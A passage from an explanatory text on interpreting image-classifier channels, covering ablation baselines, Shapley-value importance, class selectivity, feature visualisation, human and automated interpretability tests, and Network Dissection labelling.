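The best replacement value depends on how the channel normally behaves. Suppose a channel stays between 3.9 and 4.1 on every image. It carries almost no information about the image, but setting it to 0 could still wreck the prediction, because the layers above have always received about 4 from it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes this case against zero ablation in language models, arguing that the zero point is arbitrary, while mean and resampled ablation delete only what varies between inputs.

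Suppose a channel's activation is 0 on nine images in ten and 5 on the tenth. Its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Channels that follow a ReLU are often like this, which may explain a result that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) report in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. When they removed more and more channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation, so they used zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, chose the mean because it preserves the average signal reaching the next layer. Both choices are defensible, but the importance scores they produce aren't directly comparable.

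### States the network never meets

The same objection applies to all these replacements. The network learned its weights with every channel working, so removing one may produce activations that no photograph would. If accuracy then falls, the channel may have carried useful information, or the later layers may just have received activations unlike those they were trained on.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the image. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the image as a different one or in a way it never treated any training image. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least harm on average:

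$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_c(X,a),\,M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the network's normal output on input $X$, $M_c(X,a)$ is its output with component $c$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. A constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation must be spoofing.

Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large when they tested attention heads and whole blocks of the language model GPT-2-small on sentences in which it had to supply the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. These percentages may not carry over to the channels of an image classifier, but they are a good reason not to treat a raw fall in accuracy as a measure of lost information.

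Resampling can produce unnatural states, because each resampled activation is realistic on its own but may not fit the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for swaps of single coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that, on images of one class, the activations of two channels fill a disc of radius $r$. One image lies at the disc's right edge, $(r,0)$ from the centre, and another at its top edge, $(0,r)$. Taking the first coordinate from the first image and the second from the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre and outside the disc. For almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some swaps land outside the shape, so enough swaps will always produce unnatural states.

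Grant and colleagues don't dismiss such experiments. An unnatural state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates pathways that natural images never use. Those pathways can even produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see. Which case applies depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

A claim such as "this channel matters for recognising spiders" can be checked fairly well against other classes and random channels. If ablating the channel merely confused the network, it should hurt other classes too, and removing random channels should do similar damage. In the "black widow" experiment in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, the other classes were largely unaffected. This result supports the claim that the channels matter to the class, but it doesn't show how the network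 uses them.

### Redundancy and the Shapley value

Even with a perfect replacement value, removing channels one at a time can mislead. Suppose the output is $y=\max(a,b)$ with $a=b=1$. Removing either channel changes nothing, since the other still supplies the 1, so each has an importance of zero even though removing both reduces the output to 0. If the output is $y=\min(a,b)$ instead, removing either channel lowers it by 1, so the two importances add up to twice the output.

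The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with both cases. It assigns each channel the drop in output when that channel is removed, averaged over all possible orders of removing the channels one after another. In the $\max$ example, the first channel removed gets 0 and the second gets 1, so each averages 0.5. The table adds the neuron $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ from earlier, with $a=1.5$ and $b=0.8$.

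| Output | Loss without *a* | Loss without *b* | Loss without both | Shapley value of *a* | Shapley value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

For a network with $n$ channels, the formula is

$$\phi_c=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{c\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{c\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

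The Shapley value of channel $c$ averages the difference that the channel makes to every subnetwork, giving equal weight to each subnetwork size. The values of all channels add up to $V(N)-V(\emptyset)$, the performance of the full network minus that of a network with every channel ablated, so the rule is complete. It also gives zero to a channel that never makes a difference, gives equal values to interchangeable channels, and adds up across performance measures. No other rule has all four properties. If $V$ is a logit on one image, the Shapley value is a contribution rule that uses ablation instead of gradients.

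The problem also occurs beyond toy examples. In Shah and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, removing filters one at a time was a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once.

### Neuron Shapley

To calculate a channel's exact value, the formula requires a comparison for every subset of the other channels. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1. Inception-v3 has 17,216 channels before its final layer, so an exact value for one channel would require $2^{17{,}215}$ comparisons. They used three shortcuts to estimate the value instead.

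- **Sampling.** They draw random orders, remove the channels one by one in each order, and average the change in accuracy at each channel's removal.
- **Truncation.** Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they treat the network as dead and give the remaining channels in that order zero. Removing about 10% of the channels at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so this skips most of the work.
- **Adaptive sampling.** They want the 100 most important channels, not exact values for all of them. They keep a confidence interval for each channel and go on sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th-largest value. On a smaller network this needed 8.7% of the samples of plain sampling, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

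The calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines, about as long as conductance on the same cluster.

Removing the ten channels with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels changed nothing. The top 100 tended to be in early layers, which every class depends on. Ghorbani and Zou also computed values for single classes, after setting aside the 20% of channels that mattered most to overall accuracy. The channels with the highest single-class values were mostly in deeper layers. For each of four classes, including "zebra" and "dumbbell", removing 40 of these channels made the network far worse at recognising the class but didn't reduce overall accuracy.

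The experiment shows that the 20 channels are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. The network also breaks when it loses a random tenth of its channels, so we can't conclude that the other 17,000 contribute nothing.

The collapse also makes the Shapley value less reliable for redundant channels. Suppose accuracy vanishes once a tenth of the channels are gone. If a channel has an exact duplicate, either copy can earn credit only when both are in that first tenth, which happens in about 1% of removal orders. Only the copy removed second earns the credit, so each copy earns it in about 0.5% of orders, compared with 10% for an equally useful channel with no duplicate. The duplicates in the two-channel example split the full credit equally, but in a network this fragile they lose nearly all of it.

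Neuron Shapley did better than conductance at finding critical channels. Removing 30 channels chosen by Shapley value reduced Inception-v3 to guessing, while it took twice as many channels chosen by conductance. The test favours Neuron Shapley, because Shapley values are themselves computed by removing channels, and the conductance scores came from only 100 images. A comparison on the "carousel" class used 25 images for both methods. Removing the top ten channels reduced accuracy on the class to 20% with Neuron Shapley's ranking, compared with 64% with conductance's. The number of images is unlikely to explain this difference.

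$V$ can be any measure of performance. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classified the gender of faces and was much less accurate for Black women. They used accuracy on a balanced set of faces as $V$, computed each channel's value, and removed the channels with the most negative values. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

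They also trained a version of this network with dropout of whole channels, so that it learned to classify with channels missing. This version withstood removals better, but removing its top 30 channels still destroyed its performance. That makes it less likely that these channels appear critical only because removing them puts the network in a state it never encountered in training.

### The dispute over selective channels

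People who study channels tend to pick those with an obvious preference, such as a channel that responds mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such channels are the ones a network needs. They measured each channel's class selectivity as

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation on all the others. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one. They then zeroed the channels one at a time and recorded the effect on the network's loss over the test images.

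Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the two was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks by focusing on their highly selective channels might be misleading.

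*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One channel in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

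The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over all classes. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, and slight gains on other classes can offset that. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing a more selective channel reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

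The worst-hit of 365 classes will sometimes show a large loss by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they mixed a layer's channels by a random rotation, zeroed one of the mixed directions and rotated back. The worst-hit classes lost less than when real channels were removed, so the concentration of losses on a few classes is a property of the channels themselves. This concentration also depends on training. When they applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest class losses shrank greatly because the information about each class was spread over more channels.

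In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested groups of channels in a VGG16 trained on the same 365 scenes, with 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed the top-ranked channels together and tested the network on new images, so that chance losses in the ranking could not inflate the result. They measured how accurately the network told the class from all the others, where guessing would score 50%.

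| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (two-way) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Averaged over all the classes, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. So the top 20 channels are nearly necessary and nearly sufficient, at least for this two-way test, which is much easier than choosing among 365 labels. Bau and colleagues also found that channels important to many classes matched recognisable concepts better than channels important to one class or none.

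#### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't show whether selectivity is useful. Ablation measures the effect of removing a channel from a network that was trained with it, and redundancy can hide this effect. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of all channels.

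In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a mean selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was the same as without the penalty. In a small residual network on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, and a strong reward lowered ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

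Selectivity might have shifted from single channels to combinations of channels, where the penalty would not detect it. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the combination with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum fell too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand a network.

That conclusion is too strong when the goal is to explain predictions. The training experiments show that a network can learn to classify without selective channels, but an ordinary network has such channels and may still use them. Explaining why a particular trained network answered "ski resort" requires knowing what that network relies on, and the results for single classes are better evidence of that.

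#### Depth and stage of training

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from which layers are tested, and when. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed channels from ResNet-50, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing channels in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the network, while removing the selective channels did more in the last part.

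Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers, but they removed one channel at a time. If several late channels support the same class, the damage appears only when they are removed together. This redundancy would explain the difference in results. Leavitt and Morcos mention an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity also looked unhelpful in single removals but beneficial in cumulative ones.

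Ranadive and colleagues also explain why early layers have class-selective channels. Selectivity rises sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then falls in every part of the network except the last. Penalising selectivity from the start harmed accuracy throughout training, while the same penalty from the second epoch onwards had almost no effect on it. The selective channels left in the early layers of a trained network seem to be remnants of a stage of training when the network needed them.

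None of this shows whether channels that respond to one *concept* are important. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and they say the result may not extend to other features. A channel can also have a high selectivity index without being monosemantic. Suppose a channel has a mean activation of 1.2 on digital clocks, 1.2 on cauliflowers and 0 on the other 998 ImageNet classes. Its selectivity is 0.998, almost the maximum, although it is polysemantic.

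### Removal in recent work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also used removal for purposes outside the dispute over selectivity, such as finding out how a network distributes its work among neurons. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) computed Shapley values for the 200 hidden neurons of a small network that reads handwritten digits. When training had penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced the network to guessing, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, the network still had 50% accuracy after losing its top 40. So even in a network this simple, the number of critical neurons depends on how it was trained.

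Researchers have also tried to estimate importance with less computation than removal requires, most obviously from the size of the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that weight size predicted both the overall and class-specific losses in accuracy from removal in AlexNet. Dixit and colleagues found a high correlation between weight size and importance when training penalised large weights, but almost none when a network trained without that penalty had just enough neurons for its task. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examines single weights instead of channels, ranking them all by size and measuring how much accuracy each range of sizes accounts for.

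Rankings can also transfer between images. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that a channel ranking from one photograph of a Birman cat predicted which removals would hurt recognition of other Birmans.

A network that learns one set of classes after another tends to forget the earlier ones. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use Shapley values to reduce this forgetting. After training ResNet-18 on each set, they estimate the values of its filters with Ghorbani and Zou's shortcuts and mean ablation, freeze the most important filters, and leave the rest free to learn. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes split into ten sets, the final network reached 41.3% accuracy, the highest of the methods they tested that stored no old images.

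## Seeing what a channel responds to

To find out which concept a channel stands for, people look at what it responds to, which can mean any of the following:

- the images that activate the channel most;
- all the images that activate it, strongly or weakly;
- the property it computes, such as "covered in fur", which explains its response to those images and predicts its response to new ones.

A single computer-generated picture can give the wrong idea of what a channel responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, a picture generated for one channel of InceptionV1 showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel responded to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied pictures suggested fur texture instead, and photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this. One of those photographs showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, which the label "dog head"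 would not have explained.

### Top-activating photographs

The simplest display shows the photographs that activate a channel most strongly. A researcher runs a whole dataset through the network, reduces the channel's grid of activations to one number for each image, sorts the images by that number and keeps the top nine or so. Cropping each photograph around the most active position then shows which part the channel responded to.

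The number can be the grid's mean or its maximum, and the choice affects the ranking. A grid of 4, 0, 0, 0 has a mean of 1 and a maximum of 4, so it ranks below a grid of 1.5 everywhere by mean but above it by maximum. The mean favours photographs that the pattern fills, and the maximum favours those with a single strong response.

Photographs have the advantage of being real inputs, but each one shows many features together. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a channel that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws, greenery and blue sky. Cropping removes the sky but may well leave the beak.

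### Pictures made by optimisation

Feature visualisation avoids these bundles by building an image from scratch. It starts from random noise, computes how the channel's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. For an image $I$ and a channel with mean activation $\bar a_c(I)$, the goal is

$$I^*=\arg\max_I\ \big[\bar a_c(I)-\lambda R(I)\big],$$

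where $R$ penalises unrealistic images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A blue sky that doesn't raise the activation has no reason to appear.

Without the penalty, the resulting image is mostly noise, made up of fine patterns that activate the channel strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to pooling and to strided convolutions, which move a filter several positions at a time. Both produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the optimisation copies them into the image. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. According to the article, nobody fully understands why these noise patterns form.

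Researchers can suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at every step, but both methods also weaken real edges. They can also transform the image at random before each step. *Feature Visualization* shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops activating the channel after a small shift, but a snout still activates it.

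The article also adjusts the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of these waves, from broad ones that carry gradual shading to narrow ones that carry fine detail. Adjusting the waves, after scaling them to have equal energy, gave clearer pictures sooner. Generative models can make the pictures look more like photographs, but then it is hard to tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator.

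#### Fixing the magnitudes

These techniques work well on InceptionV1 but less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied them to a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had much more energy at high spatial frequencies than ImageNet photographs do.

Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets the magnitudes $r$ to their average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

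$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_I\,|\mathcal F(I)|.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, $L$ is the activation or logit to maximise, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The optimisation can move the waves but can't strengthen them, so the penalty $\lambda R$ is unnecessary. MACO optimises phase because, in experiments on human vision, people recognised objects mainly by phase. The only remaining transformations are added noise and random crops. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the optimisation and uses the result as a transparency mask to fade out the parts of the picture that mattered little.

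Fel and colleagues used a ResNet to generate pictures of 500 ImageNet classes, then tested whether other classifiers recognised them. VGG16 recognised 90% of the pictures made with MACO and 20% of those made with the older Fourier method. On a vision transformer, removing the crops and noise made the pictures less natural but raised the average logit from 5.05 to 11.7. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a pattern that natural images lack, a method that forces pictures to look natural may hide it.

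### Do the pictures help people?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 767 channels and neurons from nine networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that weakly activate it, and had to pick which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 participants gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

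With photographs as reference images, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images helped less. Participants did no better with any of the newer networks than with InceptionV1, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some were trained on 400 million images. They did slightly worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, the newest designs in the test.

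The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among the most and least activating in the dataset. In a harder version, tested on ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, the researchers took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimised pictures it fell almost to chance. The channels that people understood well in the easy task weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder one. So people who have seen a channel's most activating images can recognise similar ones, but they can't predict its behaviour much beyond those.

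Fel and colleagues ran a different test with 174 participants. They showed participants two copies of one photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Participants answered more accurately with MACO's pictures than with no pictures, but pictures made with the older method gave no significant improvement. However, the units were class logits, whose meaning is already known, so the experiment doesn't show that MACO helps with hidden channels.

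#### Replacing the participants

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the first test with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating new photographs, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

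$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The Machine Interpretability Score of a channel is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

The score correlated with the human results at 0.80 for single channels and neurons, where random variation in the human data limits any predictor to about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers also used the score to select the easiest and hardest untested channels in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

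They then scored more than 70 million channels and neurons in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. ResNet-50 showed the same trade-off within a single training run, reaching about 0.93 after one epoch and then declining as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

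It is less clear that the task measures understanding, because people may just be matching appearances. The automated score only compares how images look, without identifying a property, yet it predicts people's performance almost as well as the data allow. Even an untrained ResNet-50, whose channels seem to depend heavily on colour, scores above chance.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes another shortcut. If the weakly activating images show corn, a participant can reject the new photograph that contains corn without knowing what the channel responds to. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. Anyone who still scores above 50% must be relying on something other than an understanding of what activates the channel.

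### Synthesised images take a different route

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines a further problem with optimised pictures. If a picture optimised for "cat" explains how InceptionV1 recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same channels as photographs of cats. At each layer, the researchers used rank correlation to compare the activations from optimised pictures with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 on average and two of different classes would score 0.

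Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised pictures had similarity scores close to 0, meaning that the network processed a "cat" picture about as differently from a cat photograph as it would a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

The researchers accept that such a picture may differ from photographs in low-level details, so a mismatch in the earliest layers isn't very worrying. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious because channels there respond to textures and parts of objects. The test covered only pictures for one network's output classes, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, so it doesn't show how well pictures for hidden channels or pictures made with MACO would do.

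Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that better pictures can't remove. Suppose someone knows which images activate a channel most and least, and that their activations are 10 and 0. Guessing 5 for every other image can never be wrong by more than 5. Without strong assumptions about the channel, no other method using this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to 10 or to 0. This is a worst case over all possible functions, and people do beat chance with real channels. But it shows why a channel's strongest image can't establish what the channel computes.

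Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its optimised pictures are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside photographs from the dataset.

### When something is missing

All these displays assume that a channel becomes active because of something in the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study channels that become more active when something is absent. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

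$$f_j(x,\ \text{concept present})<f_j(x,\ \text{concept absent}).$$

A neuron's output can depend on a feature being absent if the neuron has a negative weight on that feature and something else keeps it active. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\,u-v)$, where $u$ is the response to a reddish coat and $v$ the response to a spaniel's snout. On an Irish setter with $u=2$ and $v=0$, it outputs 2. On a spaniel with the same coat and $v=1.5$, it outputs only 0.5. The top-activating photographs would show reddish coats, and nobody could infer the role of the missing snout from them. Attribution on the setter photograph with a baseline of zero doesn't reveal it either, because $v$ is already zero and so gets no contribution.

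Hesse and colleagues extend both attribution and visualisation. Their *non-target attribution* explains the "Irish setter" score on photographs of other classes. Some of these photographs contain spaniel snouts, which receive negative contributions. For visualisation, they look for the inputs that activate a channel least. They use the channel's value before the ReLU because the ReLU sets every suppressed response to zero.

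They tested the idea on ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the channel's mean value again.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
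| One of those that activate it least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19 and on 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Nearly every channel therefore meets the definition of an absence detector, but that definition is broader than the ordinary sense of the term. It counts anything that lowers an activation, and a channel with negative weights will usually have something that does. The measurement also exaggerates the effect in ResNet-50 because it averages values from before the final ReLU, so a strongly negative corner can lower a channel's mean without changing its response to the rest of the photograph. When the network classifies an image, the ReLU sets negative values to zero before the averaging.

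The effect on predictions is a better guide. Hesse and colleagues took the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important final-layer channel for each, and pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Absence does influence predictions, but much less often than in 84% of cases.

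The suppressing concepts often came from similar classes. One channel that supports "Border collie" was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This makes sense because ruling out a similar breed helps more to identify a collie than ruling out a car does. The evidence is a few examples, for which the researchers hand-picked three of each channel's eight least activating patches.

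A correction that ignores how a network responds to a missing feature can also leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which a colourful patch appeared beside every benign lesion but no malignant one. A standard correction penalised the network for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. The absence of a patch could still raise the "malignant" score, and the network correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions when they had patches. Penalising the patch's influence on the "malignant" score as well raised this to 43%.

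### How polysemantic channels spoil the displays

The toy channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers might have an activation of about 6 on cauliflowers and 4 on clocks. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs per class, so cauliflowers can easily fill all nine places in the display. Someone would then name the channel "cauliflower". When it contributed to a "digital clock" score, they would conclude that the network had mistaken part of the clock for a cauliflower.

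An optimised picture may fail in the same way or blend the patterns. The optimisation follows whichever pattern raises the activation fastest from its random starting point, so the picture may show only a cauliflower. Because the optimisation maximises the average activation over all positions, the picture may also show florets in one place and digits in another, or merge them into something that resembles neither.

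*Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimising several pictures together and rewarding differences between them. For each picture $a$, a matrix $G_a$ records which of the layer's channels are active in the same places, and the optimisation also maximises

$$-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\cos(G_a,G_b).$$

Making the pictures differ from one another can reveal separate concepts, as it did for the channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars. But it can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make them differ in unnatural ways. A second object in one of the pictures is therefore a reason to look for photographs of that object, but it doesn't prove that the channel responds to it.

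Least activating patches have the same problem. The full sets of eight that Hesse and colleagues examined for two ResNet-50 channels contained several different concepts.

A high score in the tests on people doesn't rule out a polysemantic channel either. In the easy version, the strongly activating new photograph ranks just below the reference images, so it may show a cauliflower as they do. In the harder versions, it could show a clock instead, which would make the correct answer look wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a related possibility, that weaker activations reflect a different kind of behaviour. They argue against it because the activations form one smooth distribution with no separate peaks, but two concepts with overlapping ranges of activation could also produce such a distribution.

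Including photographs from several levels of activation would show the clocks, but would make the display larger and messier. Another option is to choose reference images by how much the channel contributes to a particular class, as Achtibat and colleagues do, so that clocks appear when explaining a "digital clock" prediction.

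## Naming the concept a channel responds to

After looking at a channel's reference images, people usually sum them up in a word or two, such as "cauliflower". This label is a claim about which images activate the channel. Anyone with a set of labelled images, known as a probing dataset, can test the claim in two directions:

- When the channel is active, does the image show the concept?
- When an image shows the concept, is the channel active?

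Suppose we test the toy channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers on a probing dataset of 1,000 photographs. Forty show cauliflowers, another 40 show digital clocks, and 400 show kitchens. The channel is active on 80 photographs: 38 with cauliflowers, 36 with clocks and 6 with neither. Kitchens appear in 76 of these 80.

| Label | Images showing the concept | Active images that show the concept | Concept images that activate the channel | Intersection over union |
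|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 400 | 76 of 80 (95%) | 76 of 400 (19%) | 0.19 |
| Cauliflower | 40 | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 0.46 |
| Cauliflower or digital clock | 80 | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 0.86 |

"Kitchen" passes the first test but fails the second, because most kitchens leave the channel inactive. "Cauliflower" fails the first test and passes the second. Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two tests by dividing the number of images that both activate the channel and show the concept by the number that do at least one of these. It is high only if the label does well on both tests.

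Looking at top-activating photographs tests only the first direction, as do many published checks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls the first percentage recall and the second precision, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the channel will be active. The two names swap if the channel is treated as a detector of the concept.

### Network Dissection

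Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the choice of label. They merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, Broden marks exactly which pixels show them. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method then labels a channel in five steps:

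1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image's label mask and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept.
5. Choose the concept with the highest IoU, and accept it if the IoU is above 0.04.

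If $M_c(x)$ is the set of marked pixels for channel $c$ in image $x$, and $L_K(x)$ the set of pixels that show concept $K$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{c,K}=\frac{\sum_x |M_c(x)\cap L_K(x)|}{\sum_x |M_c(x)\cup L_K(x)|}.$$

Suppose the dataset has 10 million pixels, so the threshold marks 50,000 of them. Cauliflowers cover 30,000 pixels, of which 12,000 are marked. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 12,000 = 68,000, and the IoU is 12,000 / 68,000 ≈ 0.18. Digital clocks cover 25,000 pixels, of which 9,000 are marked, so their IoU is 9,000 / 66,000 ≈ 0.14. Both concepts pass, but the method keeps only the higher-scoring label, "cauliflower".

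A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a channel marks 50,000 pixels and a concept covers the same number, an overlap of 3,900 is enough, so 92% of the marked area can show something else. But the cut-off can also exclude a channel that marks only a common concept. If sky covers 2 million pixels, a channel whose 50,000 marked pixels all lie in the sky gets an IoU of only 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.025 and fails. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many channels get labels but not how networks rank against each other.

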